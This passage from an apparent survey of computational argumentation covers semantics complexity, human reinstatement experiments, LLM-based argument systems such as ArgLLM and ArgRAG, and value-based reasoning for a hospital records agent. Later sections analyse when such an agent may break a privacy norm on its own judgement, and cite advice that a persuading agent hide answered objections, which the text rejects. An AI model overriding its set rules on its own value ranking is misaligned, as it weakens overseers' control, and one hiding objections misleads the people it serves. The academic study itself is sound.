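A computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. Preferred and stable extensions are harder in the worst case, because a program may have to search among many combinations of arguments:

| Question about an argument in a finite graph | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
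| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in at least one stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the last four, and the last is probably the hardest. To show that an argument is missing from some preferred extension, a program has to find an admissible set without the argument and show that no larger admissible set contains that set.

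These results have little bearing on a dispute over one phone call. Twenty arguments have about a million subsets, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Larger graphs need more efficient methods, and researchers have compared programs for the task in the ICCMA competition since 2015. Many of the strongest entrants translate the problem into a Boolean formula and run a general-purpose satisfiability solver on it, so they benefit from decades of work on such solvers.

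Gradual semantics take little computation on a graph without cycles, because a program can calculate the strengths in one pass from the outermost arguments to the claim. With cycles, it has to keep updating the strengths until they settle.

The hospital should set a closing date for submitting arguments so that the graph stays finite. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) considers infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. Even in these graphs, deciding whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. A search will eventually confirm that an argument belongs, but it may run forever if the argument does not.

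### Whether an answered objection still counts

Most researchers have tested semantics against examples and their own intuitions. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) instead showed short chains of arguments to 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. In one chain, the first argument was that Alex's car battery is not working, so the car will halt. The second was that the battery was changed today, so it works. The third was that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

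The participants saw six such sets. For each, they rated the conclusion of the first argument from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) with the first argument alone, with the first two, and with all three. The average rating was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 once the second attacked it, and 5.2 once the third had answered the attack. People therefore restored the first argument, as every standard semantics does, but only partly, whereas in the grounded extension it would be exactly as acceptable at the end as at the beginning.

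The result matters for how the hospital should treat an agent that has answered an objection. If C still carries some weight after D has refuted it, DF-QuAD's 0.572 is closer to the truth than full reinstatement. Some researchers have gone further and cited the experiment as support for the principle that an argument with no attackers is always stronger than one with attackers, even if those attackers have all been defeated.

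Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, tested that reading by repeating the experiment online. The 103 people who finished it gave an average of 5.61 to the first argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and the reply, so the effect appeared again, though it was smaller than in Dubai. A second group saw the three arguments together and gave an average of 5.12, about the same as the first group's final rating. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, and rated everything higher but showed the same drop. These results count against the obvious explanation, that an objection reminds people of other objections nobody has answered, because presenting all the arguments at once or telling people beforehand what could go wrong should then have helped.

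The evidence makes more sense if the participants did not have the experimenters' graph in mind. "The battery is not working" and "the battery works" contradict each other, so a reader could easily think that each attacks the other. If the second and third arguments do attack each other, the first is no longer sceptically accepted, and the semantics would predict a lower rating for it.

*Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) provides direct evidence for this from two pilot studies that included the Dubai arguments. Rahwan and colleagues had intended the attacks to be one-way, but only 17% of 27 students and 44% of 14 researchers in formal argumentation read them that way. Most saw them as mutual. The hospital's C and D have the same form, so a patient may think they contradict each other where the hospital sees D refuting C. The hospital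 would need to show the patient the arrow from D to C and explain why there is none from C to D.

### Which semantics people follow

Rahwan and colleagues also tested floating reinstatement, where the grounded and preferred extensions disagree. They divided 47 people into two groups, gave one ordinary chains and the other floating ones, and found no significant difference in how far the first argument recovered. This favours the preferred extensions, since the grounded extension accepts nothing in the floating case. But with about two dozen people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

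Cramer and Guillaume obtained a much clearer result with arguments whose direction they had checked. They gave 130 students at the University of Luxembourg three to five arguments each and asked them to accept, reject or leave undecided every one. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then answered again. Only the last answers counted. For the two arguments on which the semantics disagreed in floating reinstatement, the share of answers that matched each prediction was:

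| Subject of the arguments | Preferred and CF2 | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| A calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The news reports included a claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and some students probably rejected it because they found it unbelievable, regardless of which arguments attacked it. In a further test with 25 students and a circle of three arguments, CF2 matched 56% of the answers on the disputed arguments, compared with 12% for grounded and preferred semantics. The remaining 32% matched neither prediction.

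The results changed when the graphs became harder. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used 12 graphs with up to eight arguments each. To keep general knowledge from influencing the answers, they invented an island whose inhabitants tell a visitor where to dig for treasure and whom not to trust. Sixty-one students each judged six of the graphs, again with a group discussion, and saw a drawing of the attacks. CF2 semantics predicted 75.5% of the answers and grounded semantics 75.0%, which is not a significant difference. Preferred semantics came next at 68.4%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

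Grounded did so well partly because 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided under it. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever a case looked difficult would have matched it almost perfectly, and many apparently answered this way. The researchers set aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent, for instance because they accepted an argument along with its attacker. Of the other 49, 22 gave no coherent answer that differed from the grounded prediction. Among the remaining 27, CF2 predicted 79.8% of the answers and grounded 73.1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to grounded, because the researchers had chosen these students for disagreeing with it. But CF2 also beat the four other semantics in this group, which the selection does not explain as easily.

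CF2 failed on one graph, which contained a circle of six arguments. Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, propose a replacement called SCF2, which they report explains the 2019 answers better than any existing semantics. Since they knew those answers when they proposed it, a new set of graphs would be a better test. They also defend SCF2 by appeal to principles, one of which is that deleting an argument that every extension attacks should change nothing, because no reasonable person would bring it up. On that view, C should have no effect once D has refuted it, and a claim that stayed at 0.572 would be marked down for an objection that everyone rejects.

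These experiments suggest that the hospital should expect readers to reach different verdicts from the same graph. Some will treat any argument affected by an unresolved conflict as undecided, while others will work through each way of resolving the conflict and accept the arguments that survive in all of them. On a simple chain like the one from D to A, both approaches give the same answer.

### Whether people see the same graph

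All of this assumes that the parties agree on what the arguments are and how they relate. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested that assumption by showing people dialogues in five stages. At each stage, participants said how far they agreed with each statement, why, and how the statements were related. They often saw relations that the researchers had not intended, and sometimes saw that two statements were connected without being sure how. They also relied on their own knowledge, which they did not necessarily disclose, and correct new information did not always change their minds.

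Many of the relations people saw were supports, which Dung's framework can represent only indirectly, as one argument defending another. People also expressed finer degrees of agreement than accepting, rejecting and being undecided. Polberg and Hunter take this as evidence for two probabilistic approaches. The epistemic approach records how strongly a person believes each argument, while the constellation approach represents uncertainty about which graph a person has in mind by assigning probabilities to whole graphs. Polberg and Hunter describe their results as exploratory.

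The hospital should bring out and settle disagreements about the graph rather than average them out. The patient may think that the switchboard's confirmation supports the claim that a doctor called but has no bearing on whether the agent checked before it released the list. The patient is then disputing one arrow in the graph, and the reviewer can decide that dispute only if the hospital shows the patient the graph and lets the patient redraw it.

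### Standards and descriptions

Even if better experiments confirmed that people never fully restore an argument after an attack, it would not follow that the hospital's semantics should do the same. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are poor at reasoning about probabilities, yet nobody takes this to refute probability theory. In their view, Dung's framework and ASPIC+ likewise model how arguments bear on one another logically rather than predict what people will find persuasive. A principle such as "fewer attackers is better" therefore needs a philosophical defence, but apart from the experiments, they found little support for it beyond the claim that it is natural.

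This reply is right, but the experiments are still relevant to contestability. Prakken has argued that people should also be able to follow a standard of reasoning without too much difficulty. A patient needs to follow the calculation to find a mistake in it. The grounded extension does well by Prakken's criterion on short chains. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, also found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the formal verdict in most cases.

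Rahwan and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent arguing with people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer, because an answered objection still lowers people's confidence. That is sound advice for an agent whose job is to persuade. But a records agent that followed it would leave both C and the switchboard's reply out of its account to the patient, who would never learn that the caller's identity had been in question.

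## Getting the arguments from a language model

So far, the arguments about the doctor's call have been given, along with their attacks and scores. A records agent would have to produce them from what the doctor says and what the hospital has on file, while the doctor waits. Recent systems get the arguments from a language model and use a formal semantics to compute the verdict. This makes decisions easier to inspect but often doesn't make them more accurate.

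### Four stages

Han and colleagues find the same four stages in the systems they review:

1. Construction: the system writes or collects arguments and works out which of them support or attack which.
2. Assessment: it scores the arguments or ranks them.
3. Semantics: it computes how strong each argument is, or which arguments to accept.
4. Decision: it turns the result into an answer, either with a fixed rule such as "release the list at 0.5 or above" or by passing the result to a language model.

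A language model usually constructs and assesses the arguments. Ordinary software then applies the semantics, so the same graph always gives the same result. Vasileiou and colleagues favour this separation because a person can change one argument and have the software recompute everything that depends on it. They also want each argument to point to the passage it came from, so that a reader can check whether the model made it up.

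Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study in which language models did well on each task in preparing an argumentative essay, but worse when the tasks were chained together. A formal semantics also cannot supply arguments that are missing from the graph. If the model does not produce C, the objection that nobody checked the caller, the calculation will favour B and give no sign that anything is missing.

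### ArgLLM

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLM, which decides whether a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that the agent should release the allergy list. ArgLLM prompts a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, and lets the model answer "N/A" if it has no convincing argument. In a separate prompt, the model rates each argument from 0% to 100% for accuracy and for how well it supports or refutes the claim. These ratings become the base scores. ArgLLM then uses the DF-QuAD formula to compute the claim's strength, and answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

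ArgLLM can also add another level by prompting the model for an argument for and against each of the first two. If those were A and B, C might appear as an attack on B. The switchboard's confirmation could appear only as a guess, because the model generates arguments from its training, without access to the hospital's call log.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and tried a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical set. They compared ArgLLM with asking for a direct answer and with chain of thought, where the model reasons step by step before answering. The claim's own base score was either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate of how likely the claim was to be true. These are the results for the two GPT-4o models, taking the better of ArgLLM's two depths:

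| Claims and model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral base score | ArgLLM, estimated base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Medical exam questions, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 76% | 83% |

ArgLLM was nearly as accurate as the simpler methods when the model estimated the claim's base score. With a neutral base score, only the arguments could move the verdict, and accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower. The estimated base score makes a decision harder to contest because it is in effect the model's direct answer, a number given without reasons. A patient could refute every argument for releasing the list and still lose because the base score was high. The hospital could avoid this by fixing the base score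 in its published policy, though its decisions would probably be less accurate.

A user can still contest a verdict by changing the scores. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed a fallacy in that argument could reverse the verdict by cutting its score to 0.5. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) provides an interactive interface to the method. Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of an argument on the other side never increases it.

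This guarantee still allows a change to have no effect. For example, if a claim has two attackers with strengths of 1 and 0.6, DF-QuAD combines them into an attack of strength 1. Completely refuting the weaker attacker reduces its strength to 0, but the combined attack is still 1. Quadratic energy semantics satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee, in which such a change does have an effect.

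### Arguments from documents and rules

The hospital would want arguments about the call to come from its own records. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from retrieved documents. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the language model's prompt. ArgRAG instead treats each passage as an argument with a base score of 0.5. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it, and ArgRAG drops the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and ArgRAG links each pair with arrows in both directions. It computes the verdict using quadratic energy semantics. If every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG uses the model's own answer.

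In the original results, GPT-4.1-mini was right about public health claims 83.8% of the time from memory, 67.0% with ten retrieved passages in its prompt, and 89.8% with ArgRAG. On claims by US presidential candidates, with evidence from Reddit, the figures were 72.5%, 71.6% and 80.4%. Poor passages seem to have misled the model when it read them directly, but weighing them against each other made it more accurate than it was from memory.

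ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+ use the grounded extension instead of graded strengths. As Han and colleagues describe them, ArgCheck collects evidence, uses the priority of the sources to settle conflicts, and gives the accepted evidence to a language model, which judges the claim. LLM-ASPIC+ extracts preferences between rules, and the grounded extension then guides a language model's final answer. It is the closest of these systems to the hospital's own list, where N2 > N1 is a preference of this kind. (ArgEval, a system by Dejl and colleagues, builds graphs from policy documents and reuses them across cases.)

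In ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+, a language model makes the final decision. It may use information that the graph left out, but it may also ignore the accepted evidence. A patient who got an item removed from the grounded extension could not work out whether the decision should change, and would have to run the model again to find out.

Callers also leave premises unstated, as when the doctor says only "He needs the injection tonight". In *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*, Panisson and Trajano use argumentation schemes to help a language model find arguments in ordinary text and fill in missing premises. One of their schemes has four premises: a person has a role, people in that role know about a subject, the person asserts something, and the assertion concerns that subject. The model could use this scheme to fill in that the caller is a doctor and that doctors know which injections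 patients need. The patient disputes that the caller is a doctor, so the hospital should record which premises the caller stated and which the model added.

### A test on six kinds of debate

Han and colleagues compared these methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates and discussions, taken from six datasets. The questions included whether a reply had changed the mind of the person who started a discussion, which side won a debate, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia editors decided about a page nominated for deletion. The researchers removed anything in the transcripts that gave away the result.

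They also designed their own method, Qnt-Arg, which differs from ArgLLM in three main ways:

- It writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the transcript, rather than one on each side.
- It rates separately whether an argument is sound and whether it bears on its target.
- It gets the claim's base score from a decision model, which returns probabilities for a given set of answers and writes no text.

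The language model throughout was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, direct answer | 74.38% |
| Language model, chain of thought | 75.62% |
| Language model, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model, direct answer | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one level | 78.32% |
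| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.41% |

ArgLLM scored almost 9 points lower than the same model asked directly, and adding a second level of arguments lowered the score slightly more. Qnt-Arg beat the best direct method by 1.42 points, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186.

The comparison puts ArgLLM at a disadvantage because it had to start from a neutral base score, but ablations, which remove parts of a method to measure their contribution, help separate the causes of the gap. With a neutral base score and a single combined rating for each argument, as in ArgLLM, Qnt-Arg scored 72.37% with two levels. That is nearly 8 points above ArgLLM, so more than half of the gap seems to come from building the arguments around what the speakers said. Rating arguments and their relations separately raised the score to 74.75%, and adding the decision model's base score raised it to 78.41%.

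The stated arguments alone reached 74.75% accuracy, about the same as the language model's direct answer. Most of Qnt-Arg's advantage over that answer therefore depends on the decision model's probability, which comes with no visible reasons. When Han and colleagues took the base score from the language model instead, accuracy was only 75.30%.

These questions also differ from the hospital's. Several are about who persuaded an audience or won a debate, which a speaker can do with bad arguments. A method that correctly identified which arguments survive attack could score lower for disagreeing with the audience. The Wikipedia discussions are closer to a decision under written rules, but direct answers were already about 97% to 98% accurate on them, and Qnt-Arg only matched the better direct result.

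### Computing on the graph or reading it

Han and colleagues tested whether a language model could use the graph to make the decision itself. They gave it everything that Qnt-Arg's formula used: the arguments, the arrows, all the ratings and the decision model's probability. The language model was right 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% for the formula. The decision model alone was right 76.99% of the time, so the language model would have done better by copying its answer. Given only the text of the arguments, the language model scored 73.92%.

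A stronger model, or the same one with extended reasoning, might close this gap. But the formula would still have an advantage, because a reviewer can change one score, rerun it, and know that any change in the result came from that score. A model that rereads the graph may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the correction.

The formal step improved accuracy only when the decision model was less certain of its first answer. When the model gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, that answer was usually correct, and the formal step corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. Accuracy in this group fell by 0.63 points, which implies that it contained about 1,270 of the 2,186 questions. On the remaining 900 or so, the formal step must have corrected about 39 more errors than it introduced.

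I think a hospital should build the graph every time, even when the model is confident, and send a case to a person when the graph reverses a confident answer. If it skipped the formal step for confident answers, it would have no graph for most of its decisions, including those where the model was confidently wrong. In Han and colleagues' test, 58 of the 1,270 confident answers, or about one in 22, would have gone to a person. The graph was right in 25 of those cases and the model's first answer in 33, so neither should be accepted automatically.

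### When retrieved evidence does not conflict

Han and colleagues designed a different method, Qlt-Arg, for checking claims against retrieved evidence. A model labels which pieces of evidence contradict each other, and a decision model scores each piece's credibility. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. If their scores are equal, neither attacks. Qlt-Arg then computes the grounded extension and gives a language model all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the accepted pieces.

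One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. The headline of a report described a burn, but according to its text, the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. Given the evidence alone, the language model's answer was yes. The decision model gave the text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. The grounded extension therefore excluded the headline, and the language model's answer changed to no, which was correct.

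In most cases, Qlt-Arg found no such conflict that it could use. With ten items of evidence per claim, the grounded extension accepted every item in 73.11% of cases in the CONFACT dataset, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench. A grounded extension never contains two arguments where one attacks the other, so it can accept everything only if the graph has no attacks, and it then just repeats the list of evidence. The retrieved items may have agreed or dealt with different points, and Qlt-Arg also leaves out pairs whose relation is mixed or uncertain.

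Han and colleagues therefore tried a filtered version, which uses Qlt-Arg when the grounded extension rejects something and plain retrieval otherwise. With ten items of evidence, the accuracies were:

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, language model | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Plain retrieval, decision model | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
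| Qlt-Arg in every case | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

The filtered version beat the language model with plain retrieval on all three datasets, by 0.17 to 2.50 points. On CONFACT, where conflicts were most common, the unfiltered version outscored the filtered one. It beat the decision model with plain retrieval by 8.54 points when the grounded extension rejected something, and by 2.47 points when the extension accepted everything.

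Telling the language model which items are accepted can also lower its score. On CONFACT, the model scored 78.23% when given only the evidence, 76.72% when also told which items were accepted, and 80.33% when given the credibility scores as well. Perhaps it treated accepted items as true, when "accepted" may mean only that nothing attacked them. A patient could easily make the same mistake about a list of accepted arguments, so the hospital should explain the word.

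ArgRAG did worse than plain retrieval on all three datasets, the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' result. Replacing its uniform base scores with a model's scores raised accuracy by less than 4 points on each dataset, so the uniform scores are not the main reason. A more likely reason is that plain retrieval worked much better here. In Zhu and colleagues' test on health claims, retrieved passages made the model less accurate than when it answered from memory, which left ArgRAG a lot of room to improve on plain retrieval. On AVeriTeC, retrieval raised the language model's accuracy from 68% to 78%. A hospital's call log and admission records should be more reliable than posts on Reddit, so the hospital should not count on gains like those in the original ArgRAG tests.

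### One-sided arguments

ArgLLM prompts for one argument on each side, which can make a lopsided question look balanced. If there are five good reasons to release the list and one weak reason to withhold it, the graph will show one argument for each side, and the difference can appear only in the scores. One sign of this fault is an attacking argument that the model has rated highly but a reader finds strained.

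*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) addresses the problem in its prompts. An advocate looks for the strongest case backed by evidence, and a challenger looks for counterevidence and missing qualifications. The rest of their instructions are the same. Both may support or refute the claim, but they must not invent an opposing position and must quote the evidence exactly.

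Building arguments from what people said, as Qnt-Arg does, avoids artificial balance but creates a worse problem for the hospital. The patient is unconscious and only the doctor speaks on the call, so a graph built from the transcript might contain no argument for the patient. The hospital should put A, the argument from N1, into every graph about a disclosure without consent, even if nobody on the call raises it.

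### Repeated arguments and forecasting

A model can also write the same argument twice in different words. Take the graph with A, B, C and D, where the claim that release was right had a strength of 0.572. If the model restates A and rates the copy 0.6 as well, DF-QuAD combines the two into an attack of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The claim's strength falls to about 0.45, which changes the verdict even though nobody has added a new reason. Repetition is harder to spot in larger graphs and more likely when several models contribute, as in *MArgE* (2025).

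Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, propose a way to merge repeated arguments. They treat a forecast as a claim about a future event and have several agents build separate graphs for it. Some agents write arguments from memory, some write them with the help of retrieved documents, and others take them directly from the documents. The method then compares arguments that support the same point, or attack the same point, and merges those that are similar enough in meaning. The merged argument gets either the average or the highest of the original scores.

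They tested this on two forecasting datasets with six language models. Combining the agents' evidence could improve accuracy, especially with three agents. Forecasting suits the method because nobody can look up the answer and different sources often contain different evidence.

Merging would fix the hospital's graph, because two copies of A with scores of 0.6 would become one argument with a score of 0.6. But arguments with similar wording can rest on independent evidence. Suppose the switchboard confirmed the caller's identity and a night nurse also recognised the caller's voice. A model might judge the two reports similar enough to merge, because both support the conclusion that the caller was the doctor. Averaging them would lose the benefit of having two witnesses, and if the nurse was unsure, the merged argument would be weaker than the switchboard's report alone. The hospital should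 merge arguments only when they rely on the same evidence.

### Arbitrary scores

The scores are the easiest part of the graph to change and the hardest to justify. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of getting them. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is in the argument. The other three generate ten versions of the text and measure how far they agree:

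- Semantic entropy groups the versions by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.
- Eccentricity uses a second model to judge which versions imply one another, and measures how far they lie from a common centre.
- LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, uses a second model to judge both agreement and contradiction between the versions.

The researchers ran ArgLLM with three language models on three sets of claims, with one or two levels of arguments and with neutral or estimated base scores for the claim, which makes 36 configurations. Asking the model was the most accurate method in 25 of them, including one tie, and never significantly worse than the best in the others. LUQ was best or tied for best in 10, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each. (Semantic entropy did not work with GPT-4o-mini, so it took part in only 24.)

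Asking the model also takes the least compute. Zhou and colleagues suggest that methods based on agreement struggle with long and contentious text. There may also be a simpler explanation. If a model can generate ten different good reasons to release the list, its ten versions will differ in meaning, and a measure of agreement will count that variety as uncertainty. The comparison also put the other methods at a disadvantage, because their raw results had to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1. All three language models were small, and each configuration ran only once.

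The study tested the scores by checking whether ArgLLM reached the right verdict on the main claim. This is a reasonable test of the scores as a group, but it does not show that any one of them is right. An error in B's score can cancel an error in A's and leave the verdict correct. A patient who disputes B's 0.8 therefore gets little help from knowing that the method is usually accurate.

Zhu and colleagues tried using the search engine's relevance scores as base scores, but this did worse than giving every passage 0.5. A search engine scores passages by their similarity to the query, and a false statement about the patient's allergies can be just as similar as a true one. *ART* (2026) avoids absolute scores by having a language model compare arguments in pairs, then computes strengths from the results. A judgment such as "The switchboard's record is better evidence than the caller's word"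 is easier to discuss than scores of 0.9 and 0.7, but a model still has to make it.

Arbitrary scores are most likely to change the verdict when the strength is close to the threshold. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the question was whether the side in favour of performance-enhancing drugs had gained more support from the audience. Qnt-Arg gave a strength of 0.5261 and correctly answered yes. Without two rebuttals to the other side's emotional anecdotes, the strength would have been 0.4918 and the answer no. The graph shows which rebuttals mattered, but also how small a difference in strength separated the two answers. The hospital could have the model score the arguments several times, perhaps with differently worded prompts, and pass the case to a person if the verdict changes.

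### Wrongly labelled attacks

A wrong arrow can do more harm than a wrong score, because it makes an argument count for the opposing side. E, the patient's best objection, attacks D on the ground that the switchboard confirmed only the doctor's name. Both arguments mention the switchboard and the doctor, so a model might label E as supporting D. In the earlier example, E had a base score of 0.5 and lowered the claim that release was right from 0.572 to about 0.45. With the wrong label, E would help the hospital by raising the claim to about 0.59.

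The hospital can catch this error by asking the patient which argument the objection is meant to attack, then checking the arrow. The error is harder to catch among documents, because no author is present to correct the label. Zhu and colleagues found that adding relations between passages made ArgRAG more accurate than using only each passage's relation to the claim, but also made its accuracy depend more on the wording of the prompt. Each added relation is another one the model can mislabel, though users can change a wrong label and recompute the result.

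Sometimes no single label is right because a passage contains two arguments. A note such as "caller knew the patient's ward but would not leave a number" gives evidence both for and against the caller being who they claim to be. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to split passages into smaller arguments.

An argument can also be true but irrelevant. For example, "The caller was polite" may deserve 0.95 for accuracy but gives little reason to release the list. A system that asks for one combined score relies on the model to account for both accuracy and relevance. Qnt-Arg rates them separately, so if the relation is rated 0.1, the argument contributes only 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Separate ratings also let the patient accept that the caller was polite and dispute only whether it matters.

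### What the hospital gains for any lost accuracy

Adding the formal step has produced results ranging from several points better than the best direct method, in the original ArgRAG tests with GPT-4.1-mini, to much worse. In Han and colleagues' tests, the gains were small at best. Either way, the patient gets a list of arguments, a score for each and a calculation that anyone can repeat. The formula uses only those arguments, their scores and the claim's base score to reach the verdict. This doesn't establish whether the arguments were also the model's real reasons for writing and scoring as it did.

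How much accuracy to give up for the graph depends on what people do with it. A system that makes two more mistakes in a hundred decisions could still leave fewer uncorrected if the graph helps the people affected find and correct more than two. Correcting mistakes afterwards may work for a refused loan, but it works less well for the records agent, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Accuracy therefore matters most during the agent's call, though the graph is most useful for reviewing the call afterwards.

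The tests so far measure accuracy. They don't measure whether people can easily find and fix a system's mistakes, or whether checking its arguments takes longer than doing the work without it, which are questions Vasileiou and colleagues raise. A hospital would need to test both with its own reviewers and patients, using graphs that contain known errors such as a repeated argument or a reversed arrow.

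The hospital would still face the trade-off if it let the model answer directly at night and built a graph only when somebody complained. The graph might be a good argument for or against the release, and a reviewer could use it to judge whether the release was right. But the patient could not learn from it why the agent released the list, because the graph would have played no part in the decision.

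## Deciding when to depart from a norm, and justifying it

Suppose the arguments favour releasing the allergy list. The patient can still point out that N1 forbade it, and ask what entitles an agent to break a rule whenever it finds the case for breaking it stronger. The hospital could reply that N1 had an exception for calls like this one, so the agent didn't break it. Or it could admit that the agent broke N1 but argue that the agent had a good enough reason.

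### An exception or a justified violation

The hospital must prove different things depending on its reply. To rely on an exception, it must show that the exception existed before the call and that the facts fit it. The line N2 > N1 works much like an exception, because once N2 applies, the agent no longer concludes that disclosure is forbidden. The patient can then dispute the facts or complain about the people who wrote the line. Without such a line, the agent made the choice itself, so the hospital must show that breaking N1 was better than keeping it and that the agent broke it in the least harmful way available. It may also owe the patient an apology, which would make little sense if N1 had never applied.

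The boundary between an exception to a norm and a justified violation depends partly on how you describe the case. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that taking another's property when in urgent danger and without any other remedy is not, properly speaking, theft. On this view, a starving person who takes bread has broken no rule against stealing. Victorian courts that transported people for stealing food recognised neither an exception nor a justification.

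Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *When and How to Violate Norms* (2016) that nobody can foresee every case, so a hospital cannot write enough exceptions to ensure that its agent never has to break a norm. They borrow the philosopher R. M. Hare's idea that wise people work through a hard moral problem once and then turn the answer into a fairly general rule, so that they need less thought next time. On this view, a justified violation is often an exception that nobody has written yet. American courts developed their rule on searching cars in this way, as an exception to the Constitution's limits on searches.

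### Reasoning from the values behind the norms

Now suppose the hospital never ranked N1 and N2. The agent needs some other basis for choosing, and Bench-Capon and Modgil propose the values that the norms exist to serve. N1 protects the patient's privacy and N2 protects the patient's safety. Their method has three stages:

1. Build a model of the situation. It contains the possible states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a label on each step for every value that the step promotes or demotes. Because the result often depends on what other people do, each step combines the actions of everyone involved.
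2. Settle the facts. The agent decides which state it is in and what it expects the others to do.
3. Choose an action. A value that an action promotes gives an argument for it, and a value that it demotes gives an argument against it. Opponents can deny the facts, the predicted consequences, or the claim that the action promotes the value.

A ranking of the values then determines which attacks succeed. An attack fails if the value behind it ranks below the value behind its target. The agent can justifiably do what the arguments in the preferred extension support.

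The worked example is a British driver who is supposed to keep left but finds a stationary obstacle in the lane. This driver and one coming the other way can each continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. The norm of keeping left exists to promote progress and safety, but if the first driver follows it here, the car either hits the obstacle or stops, which defeats at least one of those aims. Changing lane risks a head-on collision unless the other driver stops, and mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. Most people would therefore wait for the oncoming car to pass. On an empty road, changing lane endangers nobody and is better than stopping or driving on the pavement, so the same reasoning shows both whether to break the norm and how.

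The records agent has three options:

| Option | Patient's safety | Patient's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Release the whole record | Promoted | Demoted |
| Release the allergy list | Promoted | Demoted |
| Release nothing | Demoted | Unaffected |

If safety ranks above privacy, the other two arguments both defeat the argument for releasing nothing. But the method does not yet settle whether to release the whole record or the list. The arguments for these two options rest on the same value, so each defeats the other, and there are two preferred extensions. The objection that releasing the whole record gives up more privacy fails, because privacy ranks below safety.

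The hospital can fix this by describing the options more finely, as Bench-Capon and Modgil do elsewhere in their paper when a simple model gives poor answers. Releasing the whole record means releasing both the allergy list and everything else. Releasing the list promotes safety, but releasing the rest demotes privacy without helping the patient that night, so there is only an argument against it. The agent should therefore release only the allergy list.

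That works until the doctor says that something else in the record might matter. This is an argument from safety, and it defeats any argument from privacy, however small the chance of benefit and however sensitive the information. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that degrees of promotion need further work. Some related systems do include degrees. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes a care agent that scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty. In one example, the agent warns somebody because a one-degree satisfaction of the duty to minimise harm to the patient outweighs one-degree violations of two other duties.

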